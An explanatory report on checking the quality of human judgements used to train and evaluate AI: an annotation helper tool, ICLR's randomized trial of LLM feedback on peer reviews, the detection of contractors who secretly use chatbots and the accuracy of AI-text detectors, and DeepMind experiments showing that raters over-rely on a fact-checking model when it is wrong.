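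The data supplier Centific did run a comparison with a control group. Its annotators were writing prompts in 13 language and country combinations, with fake personal details such as passport numbers, to train systems that detect private information. *Human + AI* (Rajgarhia, Mukherji and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that counts words with code and uses GPT-4o to check requirements such as the prompt's subject and whether its intent is malicious. It also warns annotators when their recent prompts are too similar. Separate groups worked with and without the tool on 100 tasks for each combination, and writing and review took about 43% less time on average with it.

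The tool also supplied the fake personal details, which annotators otherwise had to research and make up. This could account for much of the time saved, but Rajgarhia and colleagues did not measure the effect of each part separately. They also report better data quality, although the results they publish from the comparison cover only time.

Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, relies on its customers' acceptance of its data. Its *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) says that AI agents check each annotation against the project's rules, that human experts handle edge cases, and that AI labs accept 97% of its data on the first pass. The labs have more reason to reject bad work than a hurried annotator does, but they can't reject work for faults they don't find.

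## A randomized trial of model feedback on 20,000 peer reviews

For its 2025 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, ran the kind of controlled test that Uber has not reported. It assigned a random half of its peer reviews to receive feedback from a language model. Reviewers, like annotators, make judgements while working through a queue against a deadline, and their effort varies widely, so the test is relevant here even though peer reviews are not training data. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called the Review Feedback Agent, and its results.

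Submissions to ICLR rose by 61% that year to 11,603, and each needed about four reviews. Authors at such conferences often complain about short reviews that call a paper "not novel" without naming any earlier work. At a 2023 computational linguistics conference, authors flagged 12.9% of reviews as poor, mostly because the criticism was vague.

### The faults it looked for

The agent read each review alongside the text of the paper, but did not see the reviewer's scores. It looked for three faults:

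- Vague comments. If a reviewer wrote that the paper "needs polishing", the agent would ask which sentences were hard to follow.
- Misread content. One reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama. The agent pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.
- Unprofessional remarks, such as telling the authors they are not fit to do research.

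The agent's instructions stated that most comments were already clear enough and that it should not annoy reviewers with nitpicks. It could comment on a misreading only if it was certain, and it had to quote the relevant passage word for word. As a result, it rarely commented on misreadings, and the vast majority of its feedback concerned vague comments. The trial therefore mainly tested whether a model can get people to explain themselves, rather than whether it can catch their mistakes.

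### Drafting and checking the feedback

Five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2024, worked in sequence on each review. Two copies separately picked out faulty comments and drafted feedback on them. The third merged their feedback. The fourth checked quotations and factual claims against the paper and deleted anything trivial, and the fifth put the result into a standard format.

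The feedback then had to pass four automated tests, which also used a language model. They checked that it:

- made a suggestion instead of only praising the reviewer
- addressed the reviewer and not the paper's authors
- did more than repeat the reviewer's comment
- had the right format

If the feedback failed any test, the system started over. After a second failure, it sent nothing. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

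None of these four tests checks whether the feedback is true, though Thakkar and colleagues present them as a protection against hallucination. Only the fourth copy of Claude checked for truth, and it was the same model that had drafted the feedback. Ordinary code could at least have confirmed that each quotation appeared in the paper. The researchers had also refined their prompts on 50 poor reviews from the previous year until the feedback was good on all 50, so its quality on those reviews is weak evidence of its quality on new ones. They do not report how often the feedback in the live trial was wrong.

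Reviewers received the feedback about an hour after submitting a review, as a comment that only they and the conference's program chairs could see. They could revise the review or ignore the feedback, and there was no second round of feedback. The feedback played no part in decisions about papers.

This order helps researchers because each reviewer wrote a complete review before receiving feedback, which gave the conference an independent human judgement to compare with the revised one. OpenAI had no such judgement from the contractors who began with CriticGPT's critique already on the form.

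### The random assignment

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups. They assigned feedback to none of the reviews in the first group, a random half in the second and all of them in the third. This produced 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

In the end, 18,946 reviews received feedback. Of the other 3,521 in the feedback group, the agent judged 2,692 good enough already, and its feedback on 829 failed the tests. These make up about 16% of the feedback group. (The paper gives 7.9%, which is their share of all the reviews in the trial.)

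Because assignment was random, differences between the whole feedback group and the control group show the effect of being assigned feedback, apart from chance. The reviewers who chose to revise are a different matter. They tended to have submitted early, and they may have been more conscientious from the start. The table shows both kinds of comparison, in average numbers of words:

| | Control group | Feedback group | Received feedback, did not revise | Received feedback, revised |
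|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in review length | +7 | +21 | +2 | +80 |
| Author's rebuttal | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| Reviewer's reply to the rebuttal | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

Only the difference between the first two columns is an effect of the feedback.

### What the feedback changed

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's effect, because the 26.6% excludes reviewers whose reviews the agent found no way to improve. If those reviewers and the ones whose feedback failed the tests revised no more often than the control group, between 22% and 24% of the whole feedback group revised. The effect would then be about 13 or 14 percentage points instead of 17, which is still large.

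Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 suggestions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also made this estimate, by comparing the old and new versions of each review, and it matched human labels on 92% of 222 test items. Reviewers who revised adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received. But the agent sent 69,836 suggestions in all, so reviewers adopted fewer than one in five, while Uber's annotators accepted 82% of flags. Reviewers had already submitted their work and could ignore a suggestion without dismissing it.

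Assignment to feedback made the average review 14 words longer. Reviewers who revised after getting feedback added an average of 80 words, but those who revised without it may have added nearly as many. If almost all the growth in the control group came from the 9.4% who revised, they added about 74 words each. The feedback may have lengthened reviews mainly by getting more people to revise.

Authors also wrote rebuttals to reviewers in the feedback group that were 48 words (6%) longer, and those reviewers' replies were six words longer. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement and satisfaction, though they did not measure satisfaction. A longer rebuttal may mean a better discussion, or that the reviewer asked for more. Authors wrote more even to reviewers who received feedback but left their reviews almost unchanged (840 words, against 807 for the control group).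 Clearer reviews can't easily explain that difference, which may come from how this group was selected, since the agent had already set aside the reviews it considered well written.

The feedback had little effect on scores. Before the rebuttals, 8.1% of reviewers with feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change did not differ significantly between the groups. After the rebuttals began, the shares were 31.7% and 30.6%. During the rebuttals, reviewers who had revised their text raised most of their scores more than those who hadn't, but again, reviewers chose whether to revise, so this comparison was not randomized.

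Papers with at least one review in the feedback group had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect on acceptance.

If these scores had been training data for a reward model, the feedback would have changed very little of what the model learned. Feedback like this is more likely to matter when the goal is to collect the text itself, as with the critiques that OpenAI's contractors wrote.

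### The preference for revised reviews

Thakkar and colleagues asked two AI researchers to judge whether the first or revised version of 100 reviews was better, without knowing which was which. The researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Summarising this result for the conference in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar say that feedback "improved review quality in 89% of the cases".

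That summary overstates the result. The 100 reviews came only from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The sample excluded the nearly three-quarters of recipients who had not revised. It also excluded revisions by the control group, so it can't show whether reviewers who revised without feedback would have improved their reviews just as much. In a fairer test, judges would have rated a random sample of final reviews from both groups.

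The judges may also have favoured the revised reviews partly because they were longer. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias in a separate randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference. They padded ten reviews with useless text, such as the paper's abstract and repeats of the reviewer's own summary, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

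The padded reviews scored an average of 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Raters also scored the padded reviews higher on every specific quality, including how well the reviewer understood the paper. The largest gain was in coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padding covered nothing new.

A randomly chosen rating of a padded review was higher than one of the original 64% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected if there were no bias. ICLR's reviewers added far fewer words, and some added real information, so length probably does not account for the whole 89%.

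But subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't give the bias in the ICLR comparison. The 64% comes from comparing ratings by different people, and ordinary differences in how strict they are pull it towards 50%. ICLR's judges saw two versions of the same review side by side, with much of the text unchanged, so even a slight preference for longer text could decide many of those pairs.

Two revisions from the trial show how much the added text can differ. One reviewer had called an assumption behind the paper's theorems strong. After the feedback, the reviewer named two earlier papers that went beyond that assumption and asked the authors to discuss the more general case. Another reviewer had complained that the paper ignored tasks such as object detection. The agent suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both in word for word. This made the review longer and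 gave the authors something specific to answer, but the model wrote the new questions. To help separate the effect of length from that of content, judges could have compared the real revisions with original reviews padded to the same length with useless words.

In a later abstract for a congress on peer review, Goldberg and colleagues cite the ICLR trial and warn that length bias can distort how effective language models appear to be. Thakkar and colleagues also cite the NeurIPS finding, but as a reason to consider using language models as judges. That might not help, because language models also tend to favour longer answers, as Goldberg and colleagues note.

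### Whether the judgements became more accurate

The trial did not measure whether the revised criticisms were correct, or whether reviewers with feedback found more of the real flaws in papers. A reviewer who wrongly believes that an experiment is invalid can follow the agent's advice and explain the objection in detail without correcting the mistake.

Accuracy is hard to measure in peer review. Wang, Spinde and colleagues argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) that there is no accepted standard for a good review and that nobody can reliably establish a paper's novelty or importance when the decision is made. But they consider missing information fairly easy to check, and some technical errors can also be found during review. Goldberg and colleagues describe an older medical study that sent reviewers an invented manuscript with known flaws, much as OpenAI's contractors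 put known bugs into code. ICLR could have run a similar test alongside the live trial. It could also have asked experts to check the agent's comments on misreadings, since these can be compared with the paper's text.

### Why many reviewers ignored it

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had used the feedback and interviewed nine of them. The sample was small and self-selected. Of the respondents, 57% said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial. On average, respondents found the feedback relevant and said they would use it again, but they did not rate it as constructive. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise.

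Several interviewees called the suggestions generic. One had asked for an extra experiment and explained why, and the agent's feedback was to ask the authors why they hadn't done it. Another did not find the feedback very useful but still added two or three sentences, lengthening the review from about 200 words to 250. That change would probably have counted as a success in the trial. Some participants doubted that the extra detail helped anyone and would have waited for the authors to ask for it.

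Optional feedback limits the harm from a bad suggestion because reviewers who disagree can ignore it, but careless reviewers can also ignore good suggestions. Reviewers who submitted close to or after the deadline were the least likely to revise. Timing mattered too, because reviewers regarded the work as finished once they had submitted. A conference could show the feedback before submission, as Uber does with its annotators, and save the draft first to keep a version written without the feedback.

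Before the trial, Zou's *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* promised an anonymous survey of authors, reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them. The 2025 preprint reports no survey results, so it does not show whether authors found the revised reviews more useful. The study later appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to Liora's *Can AI Fix Peer Review?*.

### Experiments at 2026 conferences

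In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. The second group could use models to understand papers and polish their reviews (ICML, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, with almost no difference in scores, reviewers' confidence or decisions. The ICLR trial also found that reviews grew longer while verdicts stayed much the same. But in a survey after the ICML trial, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, which would have made any difference between the policies look smaller.

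The AAAI-26 conference added a labelled, machine-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents to an optional survey preferred these to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Models have also improved a lot since the ICLR trial. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that reviews by current models were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. An agent built on such a model could probably give much more feedback on the substance of a review than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did in 2024.

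NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment to make the comparison missing from ICLR's quality test. It randomly assigns volunteers, paper by paper, to review without help, with a language model they can use freely, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing what help the reviewer had. They may still need to allow for length, because area chairs in the earlier NeurIPS trial scored padded reviews 0.39 points higher.

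## Catching low-effort and machine-written submissions

Some contractors, like some of ICML's reviewers, have used language models where the rules forbade it. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do their tasks. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

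### The ban on AI for reviewers

Cox obtained a document with rules for contractors who review other contractors' work and watch for AI use. These reviewers may not use AI, including Grammarly and machine translation, to judge the work or write comments on it. They also may not use AI-detection tools, because these "are not reliable." They look for signs such as repetitive wording and very quick work, and must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one clue.

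This is compatible with OpenAI's 2024 plan to give its trainers help from models like CriticGPT. When trainers use a critic, OpenAI chooses the model and knows which answers it commented on. If a contractor secretly pastes a task into a chatbot, OpenAI pays for a human judgement and gets a machine's, without knowing which ratings are affected. The document also covers only particular projects, not all of OpenAI's annotation.

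The ban may also be meant to protect privacy. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how some of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, which can contain personal information. Pasting the conversations into an outside tool would expose that information further, however accurate the tool was.

The ban on detectors applies to reviewers, but the companies that employ them may still use detection software. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said, "We invest heavily in our tools and systems to detect misuse," but did not describe the tools. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that contractors must install time-tracking software, and that some had used AI to rate the output of AI models.

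### Evidence of low effort

AI use is only one form of low effort, and many signs of low effort can be checked without a language model:

| Sign | What the check requires | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually short working time | Time records | The annotator is experienced or the task was easy |
| Repetition between submissions | Ordinary code for exact copies, a language model for reworded ones | Similar tasks call for similar comments |
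| Conflict with the person's earlier answers | Records for ratings, a language model for written answers | The guidelines changed, or the item is a close call |
| A rating that doesn't match its written reason | A language model or a human reader | The annotator clicked the wrong button |
| A style typical of chatbots | A detector, a language model or a human reader | The annotator writes that way |

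Language models are probably most useful for catching mismatches between a rating and its reason. If an annotator selects "Response 1 is much better" but explains that only Response 2 answered the question, a model can spot the contradiction from the submission alone, without guessing who wrote it. The annotator can see what is wrong and correct it.

Working time is easy to check, but it can be misleading. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 44 had noticed language model use in text they had collected from crowd workers. Of those 44, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign. But *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones, recorded their typing, pasting and timing, and found no such pattern. Suspected users of language models took a median of about ten minutes, compared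 with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Annotators may also rush because their employer expects them to. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Xu and Malkin found that suspected machine-written answers were more alike in meaning than other answers. Their average similarity was 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the rest, on a measure where identical texts score 1. This difference between groups can't show whether a particular person used a model.

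The suspected users also did worse on a simple multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read. 67.4% answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had a model write their text and then clicked through the other questions carelessly. An annotator who worked this way might submit a fluent reason with a random rating, and a check for mismatches between the two could catch this.

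Some bad work involves no AI. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The older check of comparing annotators with one another can help catch this, but an AI detector can't.

### How often crowd workers use language models

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a summarising task. More recent estimates vary even more widely, partly because some studies count people and others count submissions.

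In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey to workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Their checks, which combined copy-and-paste patterns with participants' admissions of using AI, flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk figure may be too high, since people who click at random will sometimes say they used AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Xu and Malkin had no independent way to confirm who had used a model.

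With copy and paste blocked on Mechanical Turk, fewer participants appeared to use language models, but 29.4% gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from chat histories donated by workers on a research platform who used ChatGPT every week. The researchers matched these histories to 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used AI on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and the rate of assisted submissions had not detectably risen in more than three years.

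The study could have missed the use of other chatbots, and people who cheat a lot may be less willing to donate their histories. It covered research participants, and the rate among contractors for AI companies could be quite different. Still, if misuse is this concentrated, finding and removing a few heavy users would eliminate most of it.

Half of the assisted submissions involved choosing answers from a fixed set of options. The platform's detector checked only open-ended text, so it could not have caught AI use in those answers. The same gap would affect RLHF, where an annotator's main output is often a rating.

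Programs that complete a whole survey without a person seem to be less of a problem so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found little sign of them on most platforms. The exception was again Mechanical Turk, where 16% of the data appeared to come from programs, probably old-fashioned scripts.

### How accurate the detectors are

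Companies that sell AI-text detectors advertise accuracy above 99%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Independent tests suggest that the best products come close to this on long, ordinary text. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Two detectors flagged none of the 495 human passages, and the third flagged 4%. All three missed at most 1% of plain AI text, but they missed 10% to 18% of disguised AI text.

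*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested earlier versions of the same three products on six kinds of writing, from restaurant reviews to novels. False-alarm rates were at most 2.4% and miss rates at most 7% for every kind of writing. An older, free detector flagged between 31% and 78% of the human texts. These are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off using the same texts they tested it on.

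"Not reliable" is therefore too harsh a description of the best detectors in general, but it may be fair for annotation. NVIDIA's annotators wrote 10 to 50 words to explain their ratings. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian and Imas work, all three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, though one of them, Pangram, lost little.

When a fault is rare, a larger share of any checker's flags are false. If AI wrote only 1% of submissions, as in Guntuku's data, and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts and missed 5% of AI texts, slightly more than half of its flags would be false.

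The more texts an honest annotator submits, the more likely a detector is to falsely flag at least one. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false-alarm rates rose when detectors judged applicants on several essays instead of one. An annotator may submit hundreds of texts. If a detector falsely flags 0.5% of human-written texts and its errors are independent, an honest annotator who submits 200 texts has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

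A detector's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it mistakes someone's style for a chatbot's once, it will probably do so again, so most honest annotators would never be flagged and a few would be flagged repeatedly. This is a weakness in the advice to judge the overall pattern, because ten flags for the same writing habit could be one mistake repeated ten times.

Light editing makes detection harder. Two of the commercial detectors can return a "mixed" verdict, and a company that bans even Grammarly might want to act on it. In the admissions study, counting "mixed" verdicts and less confident ones raised GPTZero's false-alarm rate about tenfold. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested both detectors, among others, and reached the conclusion in its title.

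### Non-native writers

Early detectors were unfair to people writing in a second language. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American schoolchildren. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the American ones. The researchers blamed the detectors' reliance on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each word. Chatbots and people with a limited vocabulary both write predictable text.

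*Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the test in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three types of detector. The non-native writers' essays were less predictable than the native writers', because grammatical mistakes are hard for a language model to predict and Czech grammar offers many chances to make them. The bias therefore depends on the language and the detector. False positives also depend on the kind of text. The simplest of the three detectors, trained largely on news and magazines, wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT as machine-written.

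In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. Six detectors flagged at least 88% of the manuscripts, four flagged fewer than 1%, and the other three flagged between 17% and 25%. After professional editors corrected the English, one detector's false-alarm rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. They did not test native writers or the leading commercial detectors, but the results show how much the risk of a false accusation can depend on the choice of detector.

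A detector can also easily keep its false-alarm rate low by flagging very little. Binoculars, one of the four detectors that rarely raised false alarms, caught only 40% of AI-written articles at its most cautious setting in another study, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025).

Annotators are especially likely to have their work wrongly flagged as machine-written, because many write in a second language and their comments are short. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin has reported that its tool flagged non-native writers significantly more often than native writers, but only in texts under 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that both detectors and people mistake autistic writing for AI.

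### Human readers and automatic screening

The main argument for automatic screening is the volume of submissions. Cox describes OpenAI projects, some of which can include more than 10,000 contractors. If 10,000 contractors each submitted ten texts a day, someone would have to check 100,000 texts. Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can recognise AI writing but say it isn't practical to use them at such a scale.

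The argument for using human readers is that the best ones are very accurate, and someone wrongly accused can lose work. Russell and colleagues hired five people who often used language models for writing and asked them to judge 300 articles, half of them written by AI. The majority vote missed one AI article and flagged no human ones. GPT-4o, prompted with a guide based on the five readers' explanations, caught 78% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones. Newer models may do better.

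Four other readers, who had little experience of writing with language models, did about as well as guessing and wrongly flagged about half of the human articles. They were nearly as confident as the experts. One of the five experts missed about 40% of the AI articles, and another wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones. The near-perfect result required a majority vote, and each reader cost $2 per article. At that price, having five readers check each of those 100,000 daily texts would cost $1 million a day.

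Russell and colleagues' results support the document's preference for human judgement only if the reviewers are as good as the experts they studied. One contractor told Cox that people often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI, and that "Usually the answer is yes," but this doesn't show that the answers are right. A vendor could test its reviewers on texts of known origin, just as it tests annotators with gold labels, and require several of them to agree before dismissing anyone.

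A company can also combine the two approaches by having software choose which submissions people read. A false flag then wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of getting an annotator fired. But the reviewer should not see the software's result before judging, since it could easily influence them.

### What is known about appeals

Little is public about how an annotator can contest an accusation. Mercor says it removes people immediately once it confirms that they used AI, but its statement to Cox does not explain how it confirms this or whether they can appeal. One dismissed contractor, who admitted using AI, showed Cox a termination letter that referred to problems with the "authenticity" of their work. It is not known how many other dismissed contractors were innocent.

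The document's rules would make an appeal difficult, because they forbid reviewers to tell annotators why they suspect AI. The stated reason is that people could hide AI use more easily if they knew what reviewers looked for. That is a real concern, but an annotator who doesn't know the evidence can do little except deny the charge. A detector's score is just as hard to answer, because it gives only a verdict and a probability, with no equivalent of the copied source that a plagiarism checker can show. A second reviewer could judge the same work without knowing the first one's conclusion, which would keep the signs secret.

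Losing this work can cause serious financial trouble. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 86% of data workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and the median wage was $15 an hour.

Academic researchers vary widely in how they respond to workers' AI use. Of the 44 in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed it, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, while 13 took no action. On the platform that Guntuku studied, workers who used AI were almost always paid, even when the instructions prohibited AI use.

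A company can reject a submission on weaker evidence than it would need to dismiss the annotator who wrote it. If it rejects a sound submission, it loses one annotation and can still pay the annotator. More than half of the 44 researchers left suspect answers out of their data, and about a quarter kept them with a label.

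## Google DeepMind's experiments on raters who defer to the checking model

Annotators with an approved checking model can hand over their judgement without meaning to, by accepting whatever the model concludes. The effect is much the same as when a contractor deliberately and secretly pastes a task into a chatbot. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested how much people defer to the model when they check facts, and whether this depends on which parts of the model's work they see.

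### Automation bias and its two errors

Psychologists call the general tendency automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers studied it in aviation and healthcare long before chatbots existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers both following wrong advice (a commission error) and missing a problem because the system did not point it out (an omission error).

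Suppose a critic model comments on three lines of a program. An annotator makes a commission error by marking the answer down for a nonexistent bug that the critic reported, and an omission error by missing a real bug on a fourth line that they would have found working alone. OpenAI's contractors seldom added anything to a pre-filled critique, so they may have made some omission errors.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group without the software. The control group presumably checked more carefully because they had no warnings to rely on.

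### A model that checks facts

The DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), used a test set of 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. An illustrative example, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

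The checking model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on fact-checks that people had written. Given a sentence about strawberries as a good source of vitamin C, it works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into claims, here that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of what a person needs.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It picks out word-for-word quotations, for instance that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg.
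4. It explains what the quotations imply about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim does.

Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times on each sentence. A program threw out the runs with formatting mistakes, which left about 33 on average. The majority verdict of these runs was the model's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it was the model's confidence. For example, if 30 of 33 runs give the same verdict, confidence is 0.91. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 because there are only two verdicts.

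Vote share measures consistency, so it is useful only if the model's answers tend to vary when it is wrong. On these sentences they mostly did, and accuracy rose fairly steadily with vote share.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They had passed a general competence filter but were not trained fact-checkers. In the first round, 475 of them judged the sentences without the model's help, at about 25 sentences an hour.

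The model was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a single rater was right on 75.1%. Between five and six raters saw each sentence on average, and their majority verdict was right on 80.6%. An appendix gives 84.7% for what appears to be the same experiment, which is still below the model's accuracy. The scoring somewhat disadvantaged the raters, because it counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong and the model didn't have that option.

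A company looking only at these totals would drop the raters and use the model. Jain and colleagues instead split the work by confidence. They accepted the model's rating when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the raters' majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%, so the switch gained

280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30 correct ratings.

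Thirty out of 1,918 is 1.6 percentage points, which took the total from 87.7% to 89.3%.

This worked because the sentences that were hard for the model were less hard for people. The published figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the model was right about 92% of the time and the raters' majority vote about 82%. On the doubtful sentences, the model's accuracy was about 32 points lower, while the raters' was only 11 points lower.

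The researchers chose a threshold of 0.62 because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so a new set would probably show a slightly smaller gain. But the gain did not depend on that exact value, as a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone.

### Nine kinds of help

Google DeepMind next tested whether the model could help raters with the 280 sentences it was bad at. The raters were already more accurate than the model on these sentences, so its help could easily make them worse. But a model can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so a person might do better with the page alone.

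Jain and colleagues assigned separate groups of raters to ten conditions, one unaided and nine assisted. Six of the assisted conditions showed raters different combinations of the model's verdict, its evidence with reasoning, and its confidence. Two others showed search results, either alone or with the quotations the model had selected. The ninth was a one-round debate, in which raters saw one complete fact-check arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

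Unaided raters were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. This is lower than the 71.3% above mainly because it scores raters individually instead of by majority vote. Raters shown search results and quotations were right on 73.3%, the only statistically significant improvement. Those shown search results alone were right on 68.7%. The six forms of help that included reasoning, verdicts or confidence all gave slightly higher accuracy than no help, but the differences could be due to chance.

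The debate group scored 64.9%. It was the only group to score below the unaided raters, though this difference could also be due to chance. Its raters had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the model had not been trained to argue for a side it had rejected.

The evidence for quotations is decent but not overwhelming, with a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine forms made any difference and the nine comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low.

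### When the model was right and when it was wrong

The averages hide large effects in opposite directions. The model was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on about 111. This table shows how often single raters were correct on each group:

| What raters saw | All 280 | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
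| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 84–86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is an estimate from the others in its row.)

Raters who saw the full output did very well when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did much worse than people with no help and worse than if they had tossed a coin, which clearly shows that they relied on the model too much. Over the 280 sentences, showing the full output would gain about 24 correct ratings and lose about 18.

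Quotations gained fewer ratings on the first group, about 14, but lost none on the second. The rise from 61.5% to 64.0% was not significant, so it shows only that quotations did no detectable harm when the model was wrong.

The harm seems to come mainly from showing raters a verdict together with something that supports it. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence score but no evidence also did significantly worse than unaided raters. For raters who saw only the verdict, the drop in accuracy was smaller and not significant. A reasoned explanation with citations is persuasive even when its conclusion is false, but a verdict alone gives raters little reason to change their minds.

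Which form of help is best depends on how often the model is right. In the table, the full output beats the quotations by about six points when the model is right and loses by about 19 when it is wrong, so it is better overall only if the model is right more than about three-quarters of the time. The model is that accurate on the whole test set but not on the doubtful sentences. A company that tested both forms of help on all its data, then used the winner only for hard cases, could easily pick the wrong one.

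Jain and colleagues had tried to prevent over-reliance. They told raters in the tutorial that the assistant made mistakes, and they put a warning on every fact-check to be careful because it could be misleading. These warnings clearly weren't enough. They may have helped a little, but the study couldn't measure this because it had no group without warnings.

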